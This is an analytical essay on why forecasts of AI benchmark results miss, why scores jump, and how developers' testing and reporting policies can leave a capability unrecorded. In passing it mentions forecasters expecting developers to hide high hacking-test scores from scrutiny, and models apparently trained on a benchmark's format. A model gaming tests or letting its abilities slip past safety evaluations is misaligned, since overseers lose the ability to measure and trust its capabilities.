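Many forecasters judge a test by how hard it is for people. In interviews that Epoch AI published while developing FrontierMath, Tao and the competition mathematician Evan Chen gave reasons why research mathematics should be hard for AI too. Some specialised areas have only a dozen or so relevant papers to learn from. Mathematicians publish finished proofs but not failed attempts, so models see little of how researchers learn from approaches that don't work. These were sensible points about the models of the day, but developers were already training models to find and correct their own mistakes, and that work led to o3. Richard Borcherds, another mathematician interviewed, remembered strong chess players wrongly predicting that computers would soon be held back by a lack of understanding.

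Human difficulty still helps somewhat to rank problems within a benchmark. Before FrontierMath's errors were known, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* found that models solved more of the problems in the easier tiers. Human difficulty works badly for comparisons across subjects. Shlegeris noticed that far more people can beat o3's 72% on SWE-bench Verified than can score 25% on FrontierMath. Relying on human difficulty can also make a forecast too high. The Epoch AI reviewer had reasoned that a model able to do most graduate-level work should score near 75% on FrontierMath, because about three quarters of the benchmark was at graduate level or below.

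Another explanation is that forecasters trust trend lines too little. Individuals in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a rule that simply continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it didn't beat the rule either. This is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because many of the 38 questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. Individuals found it just as hard to beat a rule that predicted no change, which would have been useless on MATH.

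In the 2025 survey, respondents who explained their Cybench forecasts often hadn't extrapolated from past scores, and the median forecast was 20 points too low. Some also thought that developers would hold back high scores on a hacking test to avoid scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected scores to keep rising rapidly to about 90%, where they thought errors in the test would stop the climb, and the median forecast was too high. Past scores would have been little help in forecasting FrontierMath, where the score jumped from 2% to 25% in a month. The median forecast made before o3 was about 30% below the final result, and the median made afterwards was about 10% above it.

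Forecasters can also go wrong by assuming that a model will work without tools and answer only once. The clearest evidence is the Leipzig results, in which models solved 39 of the 41 unsolved questions within three weeks, before a new generation arrived. Repeated attempts solved 25 of them, and heavier-reasoning versions, one of which could also search the web and run code, solved the other 14. In September, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 questions without a code interpreter and 90 with one, though Stump and colleagues also raised its reasoning effort for the second run. Tools don't always help, however. In the spring, the organisers had switched off code execution because the models then available resorted to brute-force computation and generally did worse with it.

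People who gave low forecasts for OSWorld made a related mistake. They thought a model would need to be good at reading the screen, but much of the work can be done through text commands.

Some forecasts miss because of how the question was written or scored. The 2025 survey gave respondents OpenAI's figure for o3 on FrontierMath, about 25%, but settled the question with Epoch AI's measurements, which are often lower and were 18.7% for the same model. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra wrote that it was unclear whether her prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal had failed.

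The panel's fifth wave had a similar problem with ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters at predicting events. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) explains that many superforecasters chose an early date because they thought the test favoured machines. The human score came from 2024 and was based on different questions, many of the test's questions were about data-rich subjects such as weather and sport, and new AI systems entered every two weeks, so one might eventually pass by luck. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in playing down such a pass, but these objections are reasonable.

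According to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, the institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably matched the humans, meaning that their scores were statistically indistinguishable. Even so, the group that had studied the scoring rules most carefully came closest.

The biggest problem of this kind is in FrontierMath. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the corrected version in June fixed or removed 42% of all problems. Epoch AI had previously known of errors in 2% and used 10% as a cautious estimate. If a third of the problems had wrong answers, the highest possible score on the old version was about 67%, and the Metaculus question about 85% probably could not have resolved as Yes. The 40%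 forecast that looked so accurate would also have been about a faulty test, on which a score of 40.7% reflects considerably more mathematical ability than it seems to.

### Whether forecasts are usually late

*The AI Risk Spectrum* says that AI has "consistently surprised experts for over a decade", and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says that tests meant to last for years now saturate in months. The first claim is too strong, because the 2025 survey contains two accurate forecasts and one that was too high. People are much less likely to repeat these forecasts than Tao's remark.

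Another reason nearly all the known misses are forecasts that were too late is that those errors can be detected sooner. If someone predicts in 2025 that a model will pass a test in 2030, and one passes in 2026, the forecast is already known to be too late. If no model passes until 2035, nobody can tell that the forecast was too early until 2030 is over. So at any given moment, the long-range forecasts that have already failed will mostly be ones that were too late, even if forecasters make both kinds of error equally often. This objection applies to both the virology and LiveCodeBench Pro forecasts.

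Questions about the score on a fixed date mostly avoid the problem, because they resolve on schedule whether the forecast was too high or too low. Scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY were all higher than forecasters had expected, as were scores on Cybench and OSWorld in 2025. Only SWE-bench Verified came in clearly below the median forecast. These outcomes are few and related, and faults in the tests affect some of them, but they still suggest a real tendency to expect progress later than it comes. This bias is probably large over several years and modest over one year for people who follow the field closely. The 2026 forecasts suggest that it may have grown again, though METR's horizon is one measurement and its end-of-year question has not yet resolved.

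Forecasts about useful work may err in the other direction. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 2026), Naam argued that people who extrapolate from METR's benchmark greatly overestimate what AI can do inside companies. He cited OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of real tasks that its models complete with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than those projections implied. Naam is comparing tidy test problems with messy work, so his evidence is compatible with forecasters expecting tests to be passed later than they are.

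## Why a score can jump from near zero to near perfect between releases

The best score on FrontierMath went from 2% to 25% in a month. A score can jump like this even when models' underlying ability rises steadily, because of how evaluators mark the test and which questions they include. Sometimes ability also changes suddenly, for instance when a developer adopts a new training method. Both causes probably contributed to the steepest rise of 2026, when the best score on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-3 went from 0.5% in March to 99.9% in September.

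### Long tasks with a single mark

Suppose an agent must get 13 steps right to finish a task, and the evaluator scores only the end result. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the agent finishes with probability p¹³. That is 5.5% when p is 0.80 and 77% when p is 0.98. The weaker agent's score makes it look almost incapable, even though it gets four in five steps right.

Steady progress looks like a jump under this rule. In Humphries's handwriting tests, each generation of Gemini made 50% to 70% fewer errors than the one before. The table shows how scores change if each new model halves the chance of an error at each step.

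| Chance of an error at each step | Chance of finishing all 13 steps |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 2.5% | 72% |
| 1.25% | 85% |

An evaluator who skipped the second and third models would record a jump from 5.5% to 72%. The same gain in per-step reliability also raises the score much more when reliability is already high. Going from 80% to 81% adds about one point to the score, while going from 97% to 98% adds almost ten.

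A model can also become more reliable by catching its own mistakes. If it still gets 20% of steps wrong at first but notices and fixes nine in ten of those errors, it ends up with 98% of steps right (0.80 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.98), and its score rises from 5.5% to 77%. This may partly explain why training models to check their work had such a large effect on long problems.

Real tasks vary more than those in the table. In Li and colleagues' office tasks, for example, Claude Opus 5's errors clustered in particular tasks. When tasks differ that much, models learn to finish them at different times, so the total score climbs more slowly than in the table.

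### Questions of similar difficulty

Item response theory (IRT), a statistical model that puts the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of items on one scale, describes a second way that a smooth gain can look abrupt. In its common form, the chance that a model answers an item correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is the item's discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. (The value of a also affects item information, which is how much an answer reveals about a model's ability.) When θ equals b, the chance is 50%.

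If every item on a benchmark has difficulty 0 and discrimination a = 2, a model's expected score rises from 5% to 95% as its ability goes from −1.5 to 1.5. If the items were instead spread evenly over five difficulties, the score would rise more gradually.

| Ability θ | Score if every item has difficulty 0 | Score if difficulties are −3, −1.5, 0, 1.5 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.2% | 11% |
| −1.5 | 5% | 30% |
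| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 95% | 70% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 89% |

A gain of about 2.9 units of ability raises a model's score from 5% to 95% on a benchmark whose questions are uniform in difficulty, but adds only 40 points on one whose questions vary in difficulty. Going from 5% to 95% on the varied benchmark takes a gain of about 7.2 units.

Benchmark designers often narrow the range of difficulty when they filter questions. Humanity's Last Exam removed easy questions. ARC-AGI-3 removed items at both ends, rejecting levels that random play could solve more than once in 10,000 tries and games that fewer than two of ten people could finish. The remaining games may still vary a lot in difficulty for models, because human difficulty is a poor guide to what AI finds hard. But filters like these make scores more likely to stay near zero for a long stretch and then climb steeply.

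### The dispute over emergent abilities

The IRT scale is a choice, and a curve that looks smooth on one scale can look abrupt on another. Researchers argued about this for several years under the name "emergent abilities." *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) used the term for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and that therefore can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. For example, OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems that included three-digit addition, while those with 13 billion or more did much better.

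*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these sudden jumps came from the metric. For example, if a sum with a five-digit answer earns a mark only when every digit is right, a model that gets each digit right half the time scores 3%, and one that gets 90% of digits right scores 59%. When the researchers counted wrong characters instead, the models' scores improved smoothly. Adding test questions also showed that the smaller models did better than chance. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, appeared under just two metrics, both of which give no partial credit.

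Wei and colleagues had already noted that exact matching can hide gradual gains, so the two sides agreed on more than their papers' titles suggest. They differed on how much of the jump the metric explains. Partial credit is useful to a forecaster, who can see models get more digits right before they get whole sums right. It matters less to someone who needs the sum, because an answer with four correct digits out of five is still wrong.

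Researchers later found some jumps that the choice of metric does not explain. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that on some tasks models stayed at chance until their error in predicting text fell below a certain level, even under metrics that give partial credit. That year, Charlie Snell and colleagues found that fine-tuning (extra training on a particular task) made the jump appear in smaller models. In some cases this let them predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability without fine-tuning. Schaeffer and colleagues were still probably right about most of the early examples.

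### Sudden changes in method

The emergence studies mostly compared models of different sizes that developers had trained similarly. Some of the largest jumps since then came with a change of method. In the ARC-AGI-1 benchmark, the solver must work out from a few examples how one coloured grid turns into another, which takes people about 30 seconds per task. Its creator, François Chollet, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2024) that scores took four years to rise from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3 then scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

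o3 was one of the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* called the result a qualitative shift and not just the product of extra computing. There is a good argument for that view in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the newest benchmark. Language models that answer without this kind of reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, despite years of growth in size and training data. If o3 had merely reached the steep part of an old curve, the larger models of the old type should have climbed it too.

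The rise from 5% to 75.7% overstates the jump, though. OpenAI had trained o3 on the benchmark's public training tasks. Competitors' programs written specially for the test had also improved gradually, from about 20% in the 2020 contest to 53.5% in 2024. The contests used different hidden tasks and computing limits, so the comparison is rough, but o3's lead over the best other system of any kind was probably closer to 20 points than 70.

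Tools can produce a jump without any new model. *Witness* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on puzzles in which the player draws a path across a grid under hidden rules. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.6 out of 100 in a harness that allowed no code and 68.1 in Prime-Agent, an open-source harness that lets the model write and run programs. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B went from 6.4 to 26.6.

The researchers found in the logs that programs had searched for or generated most of the winning paths. Claude Opus 5's score falls to 4.4 when counting only the levels where it produced the winning moves without code. That isn't an estimate of its score without tools, because it may have used code to work out the rules of earlier levels. But the higher score largely measures how well a model can program a search, which is a somewhat different skill from solving the puzzle by reasoning.

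### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player presses a few keys or selects a cell, and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by trial and error. An AI model is told only that it is playing a game and should win. The designers left out words, numbers and recognisable objects so that general knowledge would help as little as possible. They published 25 games as a demonstration. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, tests commercial models on 55 "semi-private" games and keeps another 55 for its yearly competition.

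Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the foundation kept only those that at least two of them finished. When the foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, it therefore means that some testers solved each one, and a typical person does worse. OpenAI estimated from the published play records that the average human tester scored 48%.

Evaluators score each level by dividing the human baseline by the model's number of actions and squaring the result. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle counts if the number of people is even. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 50, it earns (10/50)² = 4%. That is about the lowest score for a completed level, because ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline. A model that would need 100 actions therefore earns nothing,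 instead of the 1% the formula would give. A model that uses fewer actions than the baseline can earn up to 115%.

Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the first contributes a fifteenth of the score and the last a third, and a model must finish each level before it can try the next. The score for each completed level also depends on the square of the model's efficiency, measured as the human baseline's number of actions divided by the model's. A model that has a 50% chance of completing each level it reaches and takes twice as many actions as the baseline has an expected score of about 3%. If its chance of completing each level rises to 95% and it matches the baseline, its expected score is about 83%. The second model is about twice as likely to complete each level and takes half as many actions, but its expected score is about 28 times as high.

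### The scores from March to December

At launch, the four models that ARC Prize tested scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported two more scores below 0.5%. Scores rose in the second half of the year.

| Reported in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
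| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Claude Opus 5's score could be too low because the testers had time to run it only at its "high" reasoning setting, not the maximum (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). The setting makes a large difference in the standard harness, where GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort, 54.8% at high and 62.7% at maximum.

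The rise was less sudden than a chart of the scores suggests. Alberto noted in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* in July that Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 1.5% before GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%, and that GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly 20 times better than its predecessor from three months earlier. A move from 0.43% to 1.5% more than triples the score but is barely visible on an ordinary chart. Alberto also projected that models would saturate the test by the end of the year if the trend continued. Models in the adapter did so slightly earlier.

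Specialised systems were also ahead of general models at the start. Tufa Labs, an AI research group, won the August 2025 preview contest, held while the benchmark was still in development, with 12.58%, and this year's competition with 72.56%. The two contests used different hidden games, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

### What the adapter changes

The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness carries the model's written replies, including any notes, from one turn to the next, but not the private reasoning behind them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued in July that this forced GPT-5.6 Sol to work out the game again after every action. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model gradually lost its record of what it had tried.

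OpenAI reran the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning between turns, and the other compacts old messages instead of deleting them. The same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 13.3% to 38.3% and produced about a sixth as much output text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the comparison is unfair to Opus, whose score comes from the harder semi-private games.

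The provider adapter that ARC Prize used for GPT-6 Astra works on the same principle as OpenAI's July test. It keeps the model's reasoning from one request to the next, in a form that the testers cannot read, and compacts long sessions. The scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* hardly depend on the reasoning setting, at 98.4% on medium and 99.9% on high. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the score was 96.7% even with the setting at "none". The best adapter run cost about $19,000, against $26,000 for the best standard run, because the model did not have to keep rebuilding its understanding of the game.

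The 62.7% score is comparable with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, because all three come from ARC Prize's own minimal setup. The new model therefore scored about 55 points higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, without the adapter. The 99.9% score is a better estimate of what a customer who uses the recommended settings would get. A widely shared comparison put 99.9% next to 7.8%, and Constantin acknowledged that The Next Web, which published the article, had also printed it. That comparison attributes the whole improvement to the model, but part of it came from the harness.

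The standard harness is not perfectly neutral either. OpenAI trains its models to rely on reasoning from earlier turns, so discarding it probably lowers their scores more than it lowers those of a model that writes fuller notes. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has an even larger gap, scoring 49.8% in the standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter. The Decoder reported Chollet as saying that general settings available to every customer are acceptable, but software containing knowledge of the benchmark is not. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies makes scores harder to compare, but thought this was tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels.

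### How general the improvement is

A harness can also raise scores in a way that does not carry over to new games, so the foundation excludes hand-made harnesses from its official results. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then ran these harnesses on the full public set. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% in a harness built by a team at Duke University. On another game, the model scored 0% with and without the harness.

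The *ARC-AGI-3* paper takes this as evidence that success on games the builders had seen does not transfer to unseen ones. The example is imperfect support for this, because the game with the 97.1% score was not one of the three the researchers had worked from. It does show that a harness can help enormously on one game and not at all on another, and that a model from early 2026 could already play at least one game well when its official score was 0.5%.

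The Witness puzzles are a better check on the models themselves, because the 17 test games are private and the researchers ran every model in the same harness. Ning and colleagues score these games with a similar squared rule. Each game has 20 levels, and the first five mainly teach the rules.

| Older and newer model | ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | Witness, first five levels | Witness, all twenty levels |
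|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, then Claude Opus 5 | 1.5% to 30.2% | 22.8 to 30.6 | 1.8 to 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, then GPT-6 Astra | 7.8% to 62.7% | 23.0 to 27.6 | 3.4 to 11.3 |

The gains on the first five levels, which give the headline score, are far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Over all twenty levels, the newer models score three to five times as high as the older ones, whose scores were low. GPT-6 Astra finished 10 of its 85 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol finished none.

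The Witness harness also narrows the gap between old and new models by presenting the board as text with a legend, whereas a model playing ARC-AGI-3 has to interpret the raw grid. Without the text board, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 22.8 to 11.0, while Claude Opus 5's barely changed, from 30.6 to 30.3, leaving it almost three times as high. Part of Claude Opus 5's lead on ARC-AGI-3 therefore probably comes from reading raw grids better.

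A further experiment shows how much one missing skill can hold down a score. On eight public Witness games, the researchers gave some models a written statement of the rules. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 59.9 to 97.8, and it solved every level they tested. Qwen3.8-27B's score rose only from 8.0 to 10.1. Qwen has several problems, so fixing one hardly helps. Opus mainly lacks the ability to discover the rules, so a successor that learned to do this reliably could score close to the maximum without improving at anything else.

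Training aimed at this kind of puzzle may also explain the gains on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* pointed out that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public. In an early Witness test, the model stated the hidden rules of one puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored below Claude Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Guanghan Ning, Witness's lead researcher, thought this pattern was consistent with training on similar puzzles, though the test cannot show what data a company used.

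Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize answered that one weak game could be an isolated result, and that the older model had also beaten the newer one on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that the gains extended beyond that one game but were still much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Three of the games had been public since July 2025, so the developers of earlier models also had some opportunity to target the format. Training of this sort probably accounts for some of the rise, but nobody outside the companies can say how much.

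The foundation believes this happened to its earlier benchmarks. While testing a version of Google's Gemini 3, it noticed that the model's reasoning included the colours that ARC puzzles assign to particular numbers, although the prompt contained only the numbers. Developers can generate millions of similar puzzles and train on the solutions, so a hidden test set offers limited protection if its puzzles resemble the public ones. For ARC-AGI-3, the designers made the hidden games harder than the public ones and gave them different mechanics.

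ARC Prize considers the GPT-6 Astra result a real and sudden advance. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It also described each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play. But the foundation does not claim that the model has general intelligence, which it defines as learning any skill a person can learn, as efficiently as a person. The games are small and closed, with fixed rules and a definite goal, and most real work has none of those features. ARC Prize's next benchmark, planned for early 2027, will test whether models can come up with new ideas.

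Large jumps in scores don't always go unannounced. OpenAI included the 99.9% in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra, and ARC Prize published both scores the same day. Gemini improved fairly steadily on handwriting, but a historian was the first to report how far it had come.

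## Why a pass can go unrecorded: which updates are tested, how and when

A pass enters the public record only if someone thinks of the ability, writes a test for it, runs the test on the right version of a model with good enough prompts and tools, and publishes the score. Developers and outside evaluators sometimes fail at each step, mostly for mundane reasons.

### Abilities that nobody is looking for

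Developers look hardest for a short list of abilities they consider dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. An ability joins the list only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that it could plausibly lead to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI dropped persuasion in that version because it did not fit the criteria.

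Reading old letters and playing chess will never qualify for testing, and release tables rarely cover them, so a historian and some hobbyists had to find out what the models could do at these tasks.

A pass can also go unrecorded because there is no human baseline. Nobody could show that a model had matched virologists until SecureBio tested virologists. Several baselines are more useful than one because they show which levels a model has passed. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, describes a biological modelling test from the company Dyno Therapeutics. The model's average beat the 75th percentile of leading American specialists but did not consistently reach the 90th. For the Virology Capabilities Test, the summary gives only the individual experts' average of 22.1%. Claude Opus 4.6 had already scored 48.3%, more than twice that, before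 Mythos Preview scored 57.4%, so passing this baseline again would not be new.

### Which updates developers have to test

A new flagship model normally comes with a battery of tests. The published rules leave most smaller changes to the developer's judgement.

OpenAI applies its framework to every frontier model it plans to release, and to "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability". (A distilled model is a smaller one that developers train to imitate a larger one.) According to a footnote, models that OpenAI distils or fine-tunes from a parent below its "High" danger threshold ordinarily need no extra safety measures unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly.

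The rule is somewhat circular, because a developer would need a test to discover an unexpected increase. In practice, something simpler probably prompts the testing, such as routine benchmark scores or staff impressions, and an ability that affects neither could be missed. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the company no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models, though he was happy overall to see the policy updated, according to Fortune (2025). The case for the rule is that most small updates change little and there are too many to investigate each one fully. OpenAI cites its faster pace of releases as a reason to rely on automated tests, with occasional deeper studies.

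OpenAI promises to publish results for "major deployments", which again leaves room for judgement. It published no system card when it released GPT-4.1 in April 2025, and a spokesperson explained that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. This is consistent with the framework, under which OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group settles unclear cases. But "frontier" describes a model's overall strength, and a weaker model can still have one surprising skill, like the completion model that played chess better than GPT-4.

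OpenAI did publish documents for later small updates. A copy of its safety page kept by ConductAtlas lists an addendum to an existing system card for GPT-5.1 and an update to the GPT-5 card for GPT-5.2. OpenAI wrote a few sentences about each of the snapshots behind the name "chat-latest".

In its first Risk Report, from February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it publishes a system card each time it releases a model. Risk Reports cover all of its public models together, and under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) they appear every three to six months. Between reports, the company owes a separate analysis of a public model only if it judges that model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. A cheap model with one new skill would not need a separate analysis if Anthropic had already published one for a stronger model. Each report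 describes the models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, so a model released just after that cutoff could wait about seven months for the next report. Its system card should appear long before then, but without the same overall assessment of risk.

Governments have started to set reporting rules too. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires a public report with each new frontier model and each substantially modified version of an existing one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for updates to earlier reports. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document explaining how it meets both sets of requirements.

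That document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, commits the company to updating its report on a model covered by the EU rules if the grounds for accepting the model's risks have been "materially undermined", for example by further training. OpenAI will also decide every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. At a pace of one major release every eleven weeks, that last exemption would apply more than a third of the time. OpenAI says only that it "may" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model.

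All these rules concern severe risks, and none of them obliges a developer to report that a model has passed an ordinary benchmark.

The rules can work quickly when an ability is on the list and the tests run during development. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability, its highest danger level, in its forthcoming model Astra. The tests were a few days old, and OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the framework, so the wording on incremental updates may change.

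### Runs that miss the ability

A developer can run the right test on the right version and still miss the ability. Anthropic's website (2026) includes an October 2024 review of the company's first year under its safety policy. According to the review, some tests had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-N (taking several attempts and keeping the best) and chain-of-thought prompting (asking the model to reason step by step). The company thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. Its latest round of tests had finished three days late, and the teams had used the extra time to elicit more from the model. Anthropic responded by extending the interval between rounds from three months to six so that its teams would not have to rush.

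Time pressure is a common complaint. In April 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The company's head of preparedness defended the shorter reviews by pointing to automation. Outsiders often have even less time. METR and Epoch AI tested Claude Mythos Preview before its release, but they had so little time that their results are only a lower bound on what it can do.

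OpenAI takes this view of all one-off tests because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. A recorded failure can therefore go out of date even if the model never changes. OpenAI says it monitors new techniques and reassesses its tests as needed, but it does not commit to a schedule.

Chance can also hide a pass. Suppose the threshold is 55% on a test of 400 questions, and a model's true success rate is 56%. The standard error is about 2.5 points, so the model would score below the threshold in about one run in three. Evaluators who looked only at that score, without a margin of error, would record a failure. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

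More outside access might catch some of these misses, but current arrangements have other purposes. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will work inside OpenAI to examine whether models behave as intended and whether the company's controls work. None of them is assigned to look for new abilities.

### Results that never reach a table

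Developers also stop reporting tests that have become easy for their models. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) compares Indian models with foreign ones using only published scores. Sarvam-105B, the strongest Indian model in the comparison, scores 90.6% on MMLU and 98.6% on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems. Agarwal and Jain found no published score on either test for the four leading models they surveyed (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max) or for three foreign models closer to Sarvam-105B's size.

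Dropping saturated tests is reasonable, but it leaves gaps in the record. If one of the four leading models were the first to score 99.5% on MATH-500, its release table would not include the result. A new version that had become slightly worse at school mathematics would be equally hard to spot. Indian models are also hard to compare with the leading ones, because Indian developers report results on tests that the leading developers have dropped.

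A developer may never have run a test, or may have kept the result private. Agarwal and Jain point out that it may also have left the test out for strategic reasons or considered it irrelevant. The missing MMLU scores are therefore not evidence that anyone hid a bad result.

The survey can also miss models. Agarwal and Jain picked the four leading models from two public leaderboards and required each to have a technical report. Akhtar and colleagues found that leaderboards often omit new models, so surveys that rely on leaderboards will omit those models too. Of the twelve developers that the Indian government supports, only Sarvam publishes results across several areas. For most of the others, Agarwal and Jain found no results in the areas they compared, and they rightly decline to conclude that those developers' models are weak.

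### Dating a pass

Suppose an evaluator's last failed run was on 10 January and its first successful run was on 20 June. The evaluator knows only that the pass happened at some point in those 161 days. If the developer released three versions in between, any of them might have been the first to pass.

The end of the interval is fairly certain if the success was genuine. The beginning is much less certain, because the January model might have passed in a better harness. GPT-6 Astra would have passed a 90% threshold on ARC-AGI-3 with its adapter but failed it in the standard harness, so the interval is also not very informative unless both runs use the same setup.

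Dating is harder still when abilities come and go between versions. *Section 2* gives results for three successive Anthropic models on the company's AI research tasks:

| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel optimisation, best speed-up | 252 times | 190 times | 399 times |
| New compiler, pass rate | 69.4% | 65.8% | 77.2% |
| Training a language model, average speed-up | 17 times | 34 times | 52 times |

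Claude Opus 4.6 was twice as good as its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5, at speeding up training, but it did worse on the other two tasks. With a threshold of 68% on the compiler task, Claude Opus 4.5 passes, Claude Opus 4.6 fails and Claude Mythos Preview passes. An evaluator who started testing with Claude Opus 4.6 would credit the first pass to Mythos Preview, two models too late.

Some of these differences are probably noise. The kernel figure is the best of several attempts, which can vary a lot from one set of attempts to the next. Even an unchanged model gives different answers to the same question. In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) measured how consistent ten models were with themselves, and scores ranged from 0.723 for Mistral to 0.846 for Claude. They use "drift" to mean distance from an expert's reference answer, and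 they did not compare versions. To show that an update changed something, an evaluator has to run both versions several times and find a gap larger than this ordinary variation.

Customers who use a name like "chat-latest" cannot do this later unless the old copy is still available. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend version-locked panels, in which evaluators repeat the same tests over time on fixed, identified copies of models.

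### How long a pass stays hidden

To estimate the delay roughly, suppose evaluators run a test every T days and an AI model gains an ability on some day between two runs, with every day equally likely. Each later run elicits the ability with probability q, independently of earlier runs.

The average wait for the next run is T/2. If that run misses the ability, the evaluators wait another T days, and so on. The expected number of misses before the first success is (1 − q)/q, so the mean delay is

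T/2 + T(1 − q)/q = T(1/q − 1/2).

If evaluators repeat a test every 180 days and each attempt has an even chance of success, a pass would go unrecorded for 270 days on average, and one in four for more than 360 days.

| Days between runs | q = 1 | q = 0.8 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 15 | 22.5 | 45 | 105 |
| 90 | 45 | 67.5 | 135 | 315 |
| 180 | 90 | 135 | 270 | 630 |

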